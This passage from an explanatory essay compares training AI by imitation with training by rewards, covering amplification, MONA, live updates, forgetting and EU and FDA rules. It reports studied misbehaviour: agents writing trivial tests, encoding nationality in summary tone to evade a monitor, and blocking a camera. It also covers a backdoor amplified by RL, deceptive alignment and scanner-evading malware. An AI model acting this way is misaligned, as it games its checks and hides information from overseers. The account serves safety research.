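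Where a good way of splitting the work is known, the results are much better. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Separate calls to a small language model chose each move, seeing only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other, and discarded answers that were badly formatted or too long. If each answer is right with probability $p$ and all the wrong ones agree, a lead of $k$ votes picks the wrong move with probability

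$$\frac{1}{1+\big(p/(1-p)\big)^{k}}.$$

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, a system without voting would make about 1,000 mistakes over roughly a million moves. Accepting an answer only once it leads by three votes cuts the chance of any mistake in the whole run to about 0.1%, assuming errors are independent. The real system made no mistakes, although one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

This is a good reply to the worry that errors must build up over many small steps. It applies less well to the loop's training rounds, because a misunderstanding the model learned from its teacher will appear in every vote. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy themselves. They distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and ask whether there are important problems that nobody can split, or whose split would take too much computation to find.

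### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, wrote a critique of Christiano's approach in 2018. He imagined workers who begin the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening, and asked how any number of them could invent a calculus-based method for training neural networks. They might do it by following instructions for a computation that none of them understands, but then their good intentions would not influence the result. He compared them to the man in the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, who answers messages in Chinese by following rules and so cannot use his answers to say which food he likes.

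Christiano replied that bad aims come from specific optimisation pressures, not merely from a system's parts understanding little. He would therefore start with weak agents that are free of bad aims and combine them in ways that add none. He agreed that well-meaning workers could still carry out a harmful search together. He thought the underlying disagreement was about how far thinking can be split up, and he hoped to settle it with simple experiments.

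Yudkowsky also had doubts about the copying itself. He found the central idea valuable, because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would have only that person's properties, without side effects that a reward had failed to penalise. But exact copying can be harder than doing the job well. For example, it is harder to build a program that plays Go indistinguishably from a past master than one that beats him. An AI able to copy people that closely might already be dangerous. A rougher copy that is slightly less clever than the person may be just as trustworthy, but one that merely looks the same to an inspector could differ in any way the inspector cannot detect.

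Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his plan did not rely on it. He wanted a stronger overseer to examine the weaker model's reasoning, and training methods that prevent catastrophic failures in unusual situations. He considered both hard problems. On this view, a company could not rely on imitation alone for safety and would have to pay for inspections as well as the amplification loop.

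### Do people correct better with the model's help?

The next model can improve only if the helped person does better than the current model alone. Christiano and colleagues note that the help may be very inefficient, as long as it leads to some improvement. Recent experiments show that even some improvement is not guaranteed.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI system and paid raters check 1,918 sentences from AI-written answers for factual accuracy. The AI judged 87.7% of them correctly, and the raters' majority verdict was correct for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters were correct 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to the raters and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing the raters search results and quotations that the AI had found raised it to 91.3%.

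The error rate therefore fell from 12.3% to 8.7%, a reduction of 29%, slightly more than the quarter assumed for the support team. People had to judge only 15% of the sentences. Hubinger allows for this, since the model can stand in for the person when it is confident. But judging by these figures, more than half of the AI's mistakes were on sentences it was confident about. No person checked those sentences, so a loop with this rule would keep copying the mistakes.

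When raters also saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly warns that a rater who receives the answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to it. As the raters in Jain and colleagues' study gained experience, the search results stopped helping and the more leading kinds of help did harm. A company therefore could not assume that the gain from its first round would repeat in later ones.

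A broader test in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) was less encouraging. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. Three raters voted on each question. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and with short reasons. Others worked with Gemini, which split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

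| Kind of help | Model alone | People alone | People with help | Model's mistakes that people got right: alone | Model's mistakes that people got right: with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 65.3% | 62.5% | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 63.4% | 62.5% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

*Accuracy in the experiments by Shi and colleagues. Gemini's accuracy alone is calculated from their other figures.*

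A model that perfectly copied the people helped by Sonnet would have been 3.6 points less accurate than Sonnet, while one that copied the people helped by Gemini would have been about one point more accurate than Gemini. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the helped raters, because on two of the eight sets of questions the models working alone could search the web and the assistants helping the raters could not. The raters were also crowd workers, and trained support staff might do better.

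The last two columns are more worrying for the loop, because human correction is most useful where the model is wrong, and people who had the model's help came to share its mistakes. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about lying and 16% on questions about values. On questions about different cultures, Gemini left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

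If a support team falls into this habit, the loop goes back to filtering the model's drafts by whether staff accept them. To keep it a form of imitation, the company could have staff write their own reply before they see a draft, or have the model supply only evidence, as in Jain and colleagues' best condition. Either change would slow the staff down, though the company bought the assistant to save them time.

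### Parts of the loop in products

Several companies have run parts of this loop, but it is unclear whether any has run all of it without a score. At Airbnb, the model helped support agents but learned from their preferences. Keeta's repairs cut confirmed mistakes in simulated conversations by an average of about a fifth per round, which is close to the rate in the invented example, but an outside AI took the place of the person helped by the model.

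Cursor's records of developers working with coding agents are probably the closest thing to Amp(M) at scale. They show people dividing up a job, giving parts of it to a model and correcting its output. After training Grok 4.5 to predict these records, the companies could have repeated the process with developers using the new model, but they used RL instead.

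## Approving each step: myopic training with a far-sighted judge

A developer that moves from imitation to RL, as Cursor and SpaceXAI did, can still limit what the agent learns from the reward. It can have a judge score each action when the agent takes it, and never change that score based on what happens later. The agent can then learn things nobody has demonstrated, as long as the judge can see why they are a good idea.

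The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo illustrated the difference in 2020 with an agent that sends an email. Under ordinary RL, the developer can wait and reward the agent if the reply is good. The training algorithm then passes credit back to the email. Under myopic training, the judge has to decide whether the email is good before anyone replies.

Suppose the agent emails suppliers to ask for lower prices. A plain request works 30% of the time, a request that mentions an invented quote from a rival works 45% of the time, and an offer to pay early works 60% of the time. Ordinary RL will favour the offer to pay early if the agent happens to try it, and otherwise the invented quote. A judge who knows that the quote is invented will give that email a low score, however well it works. But a judge who doesn't realise that suppliers care about early payment will also give the offer to pay early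 a low score, and the agent won't learn to make it.

### The debate between Ngo and Shah

Ngo opposed relying mainly on myopic training, partly because the judge has to foresee every method the agent is supposed to learn and so probably has to be more intelligent than the agent. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from whether it won its games. Ngo thought that if people had first needed to understand the advantages of each move, AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer to develop.

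He also doubted that myopic training would prevent dangerous long-term plans. Let $M(s,a)$ be the judge's approval of action $a$ in situation $s$. For any such approval scores, Ngo showed how to write a reward that makes the same behaviour optimal under ordinary RL:

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a').$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is the discount that RL applies to later rewards. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the judge gives an email 0.8 and would give the best next action 0.5, then the equivalent reward for the email is 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.35. An ordinary RL agent that receives 0.35 now and expects 0.5 one step later values the email at 0.8, as the judge did. So if planning ahead benefits an agent under one kind of training, it also benefits the agent under the other.

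One commenter objected that every way of behaving, even acting at random, is optimal for some reward, so the existence of an equivalent reward doesn't show that approval is as dangerous as the rewards people actually write.

Ngo illustrated manipulation with an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favour of AI. The judge has to predict the rest of the book to evaluate the first paragraph. If the prediction is detailed enough, the propaganda influences the judge into approving that paragraph. If the prediction is too vague for that, Ngo argued, it is probably also too vague for judging other complicated plans, such as which nuts and bolts a rocket will need months later. A judge good enough to train a competitive agent would in effect already be evaluating predicted outcomes, so developers would prefer to evaluate real ones.

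Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that mistakes in approval do less harm than mistakes in reward. A slightly wrong reward can make a catastrophic plan worthwhile, because many plans for collecting more of almost any reward involve gaining power. Slightly wrong approval is unlikely to do this, since the judge would have to approve of the steps that lead to the catastrophe. Shah gave the example of a boat in a racing game that learned to go round in circles, which a person judging each action would not have approved. Composer's broken tool calls look like a similar case, because a judge of single actions would probably not have approved of making them deliberately. Ngo answered that a supervisor who notices bad behaviour can penalise it through the reward just as well. Shah thought that people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards.

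Shah also suggested that the judge could watch the whole attempt before scoring its individual actions, which would remove much of the extra burden. Ngo thought this would bring back the incentive to manipulate. If ten actions together mislead the judge into admiring the final result, the judge will approve of all ten, and training will reinforce them just as ordinary RL would.

For superhuman tasks such as Go, Shah proposed using amplification or debate to keep the judge ahead of the agent. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. The judge would be slow and expensive, and the agent would learn to quickly produce what the judge could recognise as good. Hubinger added that imitative amplification avoids the problem of the novel because nobody evaluates the consequences of the model's output. Ngo agreed but didn't expect imitative amplification to be competitive.

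By the end, Ngo and Shah agreed that they differed over whether people can approve of an action without estimating how good its consequences are. Shah conceded that a judge less intelligent than the agent would probably have to focus on consequences. Ngo said that the answer for a more intelligent judge depended on what happens during amplification, and left that open. They also agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking, since an agent may have to reason about distant consequences to find actions that a far-sighted judge will approve. Ngo recommended adding some myopic supervision to a largely non-myopic process.

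### How MONA works

Shah later became the senior author of a method that puts approval into practice. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combined myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary RL trains an agent to choose the action $a_i$ at step $i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big],$$

the immediate reward plus all the discounted rewards that follow until the last step, $T$. MONA replaces the sum with the judge's forecast:

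$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i).$$

The first term is again the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the judge's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The judge may spend days on research or ask the agent to explain itself, but must not check what the action led to.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more steps together earn a high reward that none would earn alone. It does nothing to prevent hacks within a single step, but in a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that these are usually easier to spot and less dangerous, because one step gives the agent less room to undermine the judge.

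### Three hacks that ordinary RL learned

In each of their three main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary RL and MONA the same rewards. The two methods differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first task, the agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another copy of the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Passing the tests counted ten times as much as writing them. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary RL was writing the same trivial test ten times. On a sorting problem, for example, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent scored lower on the measured reward but did much better on hidden tests of whether the code worked.

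In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision scored 1 point and a wrong one scored −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

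The agent trained with ordinary RL earned a nearly perfect score without alerting the monitor, by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. When a teacher earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the summary described her finances favourably if she was Welsh and warned of an "extremely low margin" if she was English. Changing only the nationality on the applications made this agent's performance collapse. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with either nationality.

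The monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and ordinary RL still taught it to use tone instead. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary RL can teach a model to pass itself hidden information, but weaker evidence that a monitor's penalties teach it to hide information.

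The third task was a 4×4 grid game in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, but the agent earned a point for every box in the hole. Ordinary RL learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the data Google DeepMind released and found that the agent trained with ordinary RL hacked the game 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never hacked it and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

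That approval came from an ideal player who pushed in only one box. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, they could still get good results by letting the agent optimise over several steps instead of one, but too many steps brought the hack back.

These are small demonstrations, and the two language tasks had only two steps each. Co-author David Lindner discussed their weaknesses on a podcast in June 2025, where the host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that a trivial test is as correct as a thorough one. MONA removed the incentive to write trivial tests, but the stated reward did not favour thorough ones. Lindner thought the scoring model had slightly favoured thorough tests without instructions to do so, and that the agent had no initial tendency to write trivial ones. A product team could not count on either. In the loan task, nothing rewarded the MONA agent for a useful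 summary, but the applications were so short that it could repeat nearly everything. Lindner expected it to do worse if the applications were long and the summaries had to be brief.

### Judges who look at results

Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval depends on outcomes. In the loan task, they had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used the result as the approval score. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, this time to influence the frozen model. This supports Ngo's warning about judges who watch how an attempt turns out before they approve its steps.

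Their advice on designing approval runs from a judge who relies entirely on foresight to one who simply waits for the outcome.

| How the judge scores the email to a supplier | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the judge to finish the negotiation personally | Rejects plans that the judge could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent carries on | Misses good emails whose value the judge cannot see |
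| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may expect a trick to work without mentioning that it is a trick |
| Finishes the negotiation, for real or in simulation, and uses the result | The email may steer the judge into completing a trick |
| Simulates the agent finishing the negotiation | Rewards any trick that works in the simulation |
| Waits for the real result | Is the same as ordinary RL |

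*Ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety according to Farquhar and colleagues, applied to the email agent.*

They expect the second design to be the right choice in many cases. It is still vulnerable to the problem in Ngo's example of the novel, which Filan put to Lindner. Lindner accepted that a manipulative plan could be optimal under MONA, but thought an agent was unlikely to learn one, because the early steps of such a plan usually look strange and a judge would score them below an ordinary step. Filan thought the danger was greatest with a judge who can tell that an action will pay off but not that the way it does so is bad. For example, the agent might set up a company, and the judge might be able to forecast its profits but not its methods. Lindner found it hard to think of many realistic cases. Filan and Lindner disagree about how often such judges occur,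 and two-step experiments can't settle that.

### What the method gives up

MONA can exceed the demonstrator ceiling that limits imitation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after each action, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert in every situation. The agent can always choose the expert's action, and it chooses a different one wherever that has a higher value. But the proof assumes that the approval scores are exact. A real judge will overrate some actions, and training will then favour them.

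The agent also misses good plans that the judge doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee, which at first looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. They say such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, was less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they had seen it. He suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement to measure how far it could surpass its judge. Lindner liked the proposal. He often recognises a student's research idea as excellent even though he would not have thought of it himself.

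Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA for current systems, because developers can usually detect and fix the reward hacks in those systems. They think it becomes worthwhile when outcomes are hard to measure and people can no longer tell whether the agent's steps are safe. In their example, an agent meant to make money on a computer starts sending ransomware. A scanner catches it, but if the developer trains against the scanner with ordinary RL, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. Ignoring the scanner would also be difficult. In the talk *Optimization around Control*, Farquhar predicted that companies would struggle politically, and perhaps with regulators, to release agents that they knew were setting off their own monitors.

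One critic of the blog post doubted that hidden multi-step hacks would matter much, even in AI systems that greatly speed up safety research, and would rather spend the money on other precautions, such as using weaker models where possible. A MONA co-author replied that the method's benefit might appear as better everyday product quality. A coding agent trained with ordinary RL might learn to leave out error checks to make its code faster, and the company would blame bad luck for the later failures. If an agent trained with MONA wrote code that caused fewer bugs, the company could measure the difference without identifying the hack. He added that a company that waits to try MONA until it needs it will probably do it badly, because giving good approval takes practice.

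### Approval at the scale of a product

Some products are already trained in a similar way. Lindner described RLHF as "kind of MONA already", because developers typically optimise a chatbot for one response at a time. But this method doesn't prevent hacks that take only a single step. Farquhar and colleagues class sycophancy as one such hack, and the needless goodbyes that Meta's chatbot learned from heart reactions were another. If the judge rewards flattery, the chatbot can still learn to flatter, even though training ignores the rest of the conversation.

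An agent that works through many steps needs many more judgements. Suppose an office agent handles 100,000 tasks a day in 20 steps each, and a person paid $50 an hour takes 30 seconds to judge a step. Judging every step would cost about $833,000 a day, but the company could have people judge one step in a hundred for about $8,300 and train a model on those verdicts to judge the rest. The judges can work from a log afterwards, provided that they can't see what happened after the step they are judging.

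Lindner expects approval to be the expensive part of MONA. More efficient exploration may offset some of the expense, since in some experiments the agent found good first steps sooner. The company can also make the steps larger. Lindner would choose the largest step in which the agent could not do catastrophic or irreversible harm, perhaps an hour of a day-long research task. For an agent that uses a computer, Shah suggested treating about 100 clicks as one step and letting the judge see the screen immediately afterwards. This slightly relaxes the ban on using outcomes in order to prevent silly mistakes. If the judge carelessly approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, the judge can still approve going back and clicking the right link. Shah expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless, and thought that an ordinary person or perhaps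 a language model could judge agents at that level.

The only direct test of a trained judge had discouraging results, though it was far too small to be conclusive. In the box-pushing game, Heath replaced the ideal approval with two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking, and scored each action by subtracting the second prediction from the first. The best agent never hacked the game, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, and Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations ran only once. The second classifier also needed examples of the hack, whereas MONA is meant for hacks that nobody has noticed.

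GitHub's use of a reasoning model to grade code suggestions is more encouraging, because its published results came close to Cursor's. But a code suggestion is a single step, and the grader can see nearly everything that matters about it. For an agent that negotiates with suppliers for weeks, the grader would have to forecast how the suppliers will receive each email. Lindner said the team had hoped to test MONA on realistic tasks of this kind but hadn't managed to, partly because the agents available when the project began were too weak to train that way. It is therefore unknown how much performance a product would lose, and a rival that trains on the suppliers' replies avoids the expense of forecasting them.

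## What holds developers back from live rewards

Such rivals are still uncommon. Cursor has published the clearest account of updating a popular product's model weights with live rewards, though it may since have stopped doing so. OpenAI and Meta have also trained on users' reactions, but between releases. Meta replaced its character model about every five weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have announced continuous updates to their main models' weights from live use. A lack of data cannot explain this at companies with hundreds of millions of users.

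### Simulation before release, notes afterwards

Large laboratories can get rewards from tasks they build themselves. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, describes this approach in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). The laboratories train a model on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of simulated environments. They hope the model will acquire general skills, such as making progress for weeks on an open-ended job, and then learn the details of a particular job from the text in its context.

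On this view, live updates may be unnecessary. Patel estimates that models in training learn about a millionth as efficiently as people, but the laboratory pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Employers often say that new employees take six months to become productive. If a model's context could hold six months of experience on the job, the model could learn the job without changing its weights.

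Patel thinks this approach wastes the most valuable data. He estimates that labs use 30–50% of their computing to run models for users, and that this does almost nothing to improve the models. Yet deployment is the only place a model can learn what happens inside the organisations that use it and which mistakes it tends to make there. He compares a model that doesn't learn from deployment to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship.

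Patel's main evidence is the slow progress of agents that operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. Their results are easy to check. When an agent buys something, for example, the right item either arrives or doesn't. But a thousand copies of an agent can't practise the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Coding agents avoid this problem because each can have its own copy of a program. Laboratories can build replicas of Slack or Gmail, and Patel expects AI to become good at building them, but nobody can build a replica of a court case or an election.

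This argument is more convincing about the limits of simulation than about whether live rewards would overcome them. Suppose a new version of a model gives business advice that raises a start-up's chance of surviving its first year from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 1,560 start-ups for each version and would have to wait a year. Patel acknowledges that RL in a changing world that nobody can reset is an open problem. He wants a model that learns much more from each experience. A correction or an explanation usually contains more information than a success-or-failure result, so his case supports learning from deployment more clearly than it supports learning from rewards.

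He has a stronger reply to the idea of an ever-longer context. A transformer normally stores numbers called keys and values for every token it has read. The memory they occupy, in bytes, is

$$2\,n\,L\,h\,d\,b,$$

for $n$ tokens, $L$ layers, $h$ key-value heads per layer, $d$ numbers per head and $b$ bytes per number. With the dimensions of the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 (80 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number), that is about 0.33 megabytes per token. If six months of work takes 1,000 hours and produces 10,000 tokens an hour, the context would need 3.3 terabytes, more than twenty times as much as the model's weights. Newer designs need less, but the cost still has to be paid for every separate job. Patel also argues that compressing experience helps people to generalise from it, which a growing record does not do.

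Changing notes takes much less work than retraining a model. If the support company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, editing one line in a file that the assistant reads will change its answer to the next customer. Staff can read the line and delete it, whereas nobody could easily find the refund period among billions of weights. In the OpenClaw tests with one model per user, stored memory did about as well as training on hints and scores. Notes are less suited to skills that people can't put into words. Cursor's Tab learned from a very large number of small reactions when to suggest nothing, and no programmer could have written what it learned as rules.

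Researchers don't know how much progress simulation and notes will allow. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion that Patel hosted in September 2026, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said progress could stall if a gap between simulation and reality persisted and nobody solved continual learning. He thought this unlikely because skills learned through RL already carry over to new tasks. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said people are blown away by each new model, but that it starts to feel dumb after a month or so. A developer can fix some of the weaknesses users notice when it builds the next release, which is already a slow way of learning from deployment.

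### Forgetting, and testing every version

New training can overwrite old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. IBM Think, IBM's technology news site, divides the remedies into replaying old data, adding capacity for new tasks, and protecting the weights that old skills depend on. Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, protects weights by adding a penalty to the training loss:

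$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^\star)^2.$$

Here $\theta_i^\star$ is the old value of a weight, $F_i$ estimates how much the old tasks depend on it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. If $F_i$ is 10 for one weight and 0.1 for another, the penalty for moving the first is a hundred times the penalty for moving the second by the same amount. But every new task has its own important weights, so as a model learns more tasks, it has fewer weights left to change freely. Google's Nested Learning, from 2025, instead lets different parts of a network change at different speeds. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM architect, told IBM Think that it helps but does not solve the problem.

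Forgetting is not a reason to choose imitation over rewards. Shenfeld and colleagues found that ordinary SFT caused much more forgetting than training on the model's own answers, so a company that trains its model every night to imitate its staff may see more forgetting than one that uses rewards.

Each update also produces a model that nobody has tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that no developer can try a model in every situation. The company relies on fixed tests, observations of real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. Even a fairly common fault takes many trials to find. If, in one conversation in a thousand, a model promises a refund it can't give, a tester needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once.

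Cursor's five-hour cycle would allow about 34 versions a week. If a company ran 20 automatic tests on each, and each test had a 1% chance of a false alarm, it would wrongly stop about 18% of the versions, or six a week. It could make the tests more tolerant, but then it might miss a slow decline. A loss of 0.1 percentage points per version is too small to notice, yet it would add up to 3.4 points in a week. The company therefore has to compare each version with a fixed older one as well as the previous one. Automation makes this practical for fast checks, but people can't judge versions carefully on such a schedule.

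Fixed tests may also mislead. OpenAI found models that often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though the tests still helped to rank models. OpenAI already tracks signs of misalignment from one training step to the next during RL, and a developer could do the same for live updates.

Many customers want a model that stays the same. Goodhart described their expectation as "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." A bank that has spent two months checking an assistant's answers doesn't want them to change. It would object to a weekly update from staff corrections as much as to one from ratings. A vendor can offer such a customer a frozen version and update the model for others, but it then has to maintain both versions.

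### Feedback that attackers control

Rewards from the public are easier to manipulate than corrections from a company's own staff. A million replies from Meta AI drew only about 1,000 hearts. An attacker with 100 accounts could match that by leaving ten hearts from each. Meta could limit how much each account counts, but it would have to avoid discarding the unusual opinions of real people.

An attacker may not need to tamper with the rewards. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, used poisoned SFT data to teach two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, to call an outside tool controlled by the attacker. After SFT, the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Ordinary RL, with clean data and an unaltered reward, raised this to 40–98% on tasks like those in training and 13–30% on others. The tool gave correct answers, so calling it earned more reward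 than the models' own attempts.

This can happen quickly with the filter on support drafts. If the tool is always right, the model alone is right 60% of the time, and the company trains on correct answers, the odds of calling the tool grow by two-thirds each round. A habit that starts in one answer in a thousand appears in most answers after 14 rounds, or two weeks of nightly updates. Zhang also found that the tool's answers could give the model a preference for a brand that remained when the model no longer called the tool. Fewer than one in twenty warnings from AI auditors were correct. The poison came from the imitation data in this case, so staff corrections need checking too. However, the habit was still rare after imitation alone, and it became common because of the reward.

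### Data that customers keep back

Contracts keep developers from training on much of the best feedback. Under their 2025 terms, OpenAI and Anthropic did not train by default on what business customers sent through their commercial services. OpenAI let individual users opt out of training, but said it could still train on a conversation if the user rated a reply in it. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking people on its personal plans whether it could train on their chats. The change did not apply to commercial accounts.

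Patel wants models to learn the unwritten knowledge of the organisations that use them, but that knowledge is largely data those organisations pay to protect. A vendor can offer a discount for access or train a separate model for each customer. A separate model gets less feedback, so a small customer may have too little for a noisy reward to work, though it could still have enough corrections to imitate. If the support company runs its own model, it doesn't need to share its conversations with a vendor.

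### Rules for systems that keep learning

European law deals directly with learning after release only in systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Under Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must take measures against any such feedback loop.

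A lender learns about repayment only from the people it lends to. If its model wrongly rejects nearly everyone from one district, the lender collects almost no evidence that they would have repaid, so each round of training may preserve the mistake. Imitation can have the same effect, because loan officers may adopt the model's recommendations, and the next model is then trained to imitate their decisions.

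The Act permits such updates. Under Article 43(4), changes that a provider planned and documented at the first conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) do not require a new one. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An ordinary support assistant or coding agent is not in either group, so Article 15(4) puts little pressure on developers of the products where the use of live rewards is most advanced.

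American rules for medical software are stricter about planning. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer sets out its intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to plan specific changes that they can verify, and to state whether people or software will carry them out.

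The maker of a program that looks for lung tumours might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and to release the new version only if it finds at least 92% of the tumours in a fixed set of scans. The maker would struggle to get approval for a plan to make whatever changes doctors rate highly, because it could not describe those changes beforehand. The need to describe changes beforehand favours occasional updates with a narrow purpose, whether or not they involve a reward.

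### The case that imitation is safe

These obstacles give developers little reason to prefer imitation for its own sake. Cohen and Hutter (2025) give a safety reason in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, arguing that even a very advanced model would probably not cause human extinction if developers trained it only to imitate people.

No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let humanity die out if they had that control. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, and a model that took control and let humanity die out would be doing so extremely poorly. Anyone who predicts that an advanced imitator would cause such a catastrophe has to explain why its training would fail so badly to make it act like a person.

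Cohen and Hutter respond to six proposed explanations. One, from Yudkowsky, is that predicting people well may require a part of the model that directs the model's attention, with accurate prediction as its goal. That part might try to seize resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only ever affected one computation inside the model. The simplest account of its effects ends there, so it has no reason to consider what it could do to the outside world.

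Deceptive alignment, which Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, is harder to dismiss. A model might contain an agent that has its own goal and understands how training works. The agent would imitate people perfectly during training, so that updates did not alter its goal, and then pursue that goal after release. The model's training loss could be as low as an honest imitator's, so developers could not tell the two apart by their loss.

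Cohen and Hutter give two replies. First, an agent inside an imitator does not need to believe that its world continues after the next update, so it may never form the beliefs that the plan requires. Second, the agent would do nothing useful during training, because another part of the network would have to predict what a person would write and the agent would only pass the prediction on. The agent's single choice would not let it control an update to a huge number of weights, so training should gradually put those weights to better use. They admit that this second reply is not conclusive.

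Their first reply is weaker for a product that keeps learning. If a support assistant trains on last week's conversations, its training data includes customers' responses to its earlier messages. That data is evidence that its outputs affect the world and that the world persists between updates, even if the training objective gives it no credit for those effects. *Misaligned!* relays Apollo Research's finding that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, sometimes considers how its actions could become training data and change its future behaviour. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception, detected this in one or two attempts per thousand. GLM-5.3 is presumably not a pure imitator, so the finding shows that such beliefs can arise in a model but not that imitation alone produces them.

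The argument also covers only extinction. A model trained to imitate salespeople who mislead pensioners will mislead pensioners too. Smaller harms like this are far more likely to matter to a company choosing between copying its staff and training on ratings, and whether imitation is safe in this sense depends on whom the model copies.

### Models that side with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides evidence about the other side of the comparison. A model that tries to do what its developers want and one that tries to score well with its grader, the process that scores its outputs, behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues made what the grader rewards differ from what the developers want.

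They fine-tuned two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one way of building a list in code and users preferred another. In the other set, the preferences were swapped. Each copy read about 20 million tokens of fictional memos, articles and training manuals. Changing only the grader's preference would not have worked, because a helpful model might infer that users liked the same thing. If $R$ is how often a model uses feature $f$, the measure is

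$$\Delta_f=\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader likes }f,\text{ users do not})-\operatorname{logit}R(\text{users like }f,\text{ grader does not}),$$

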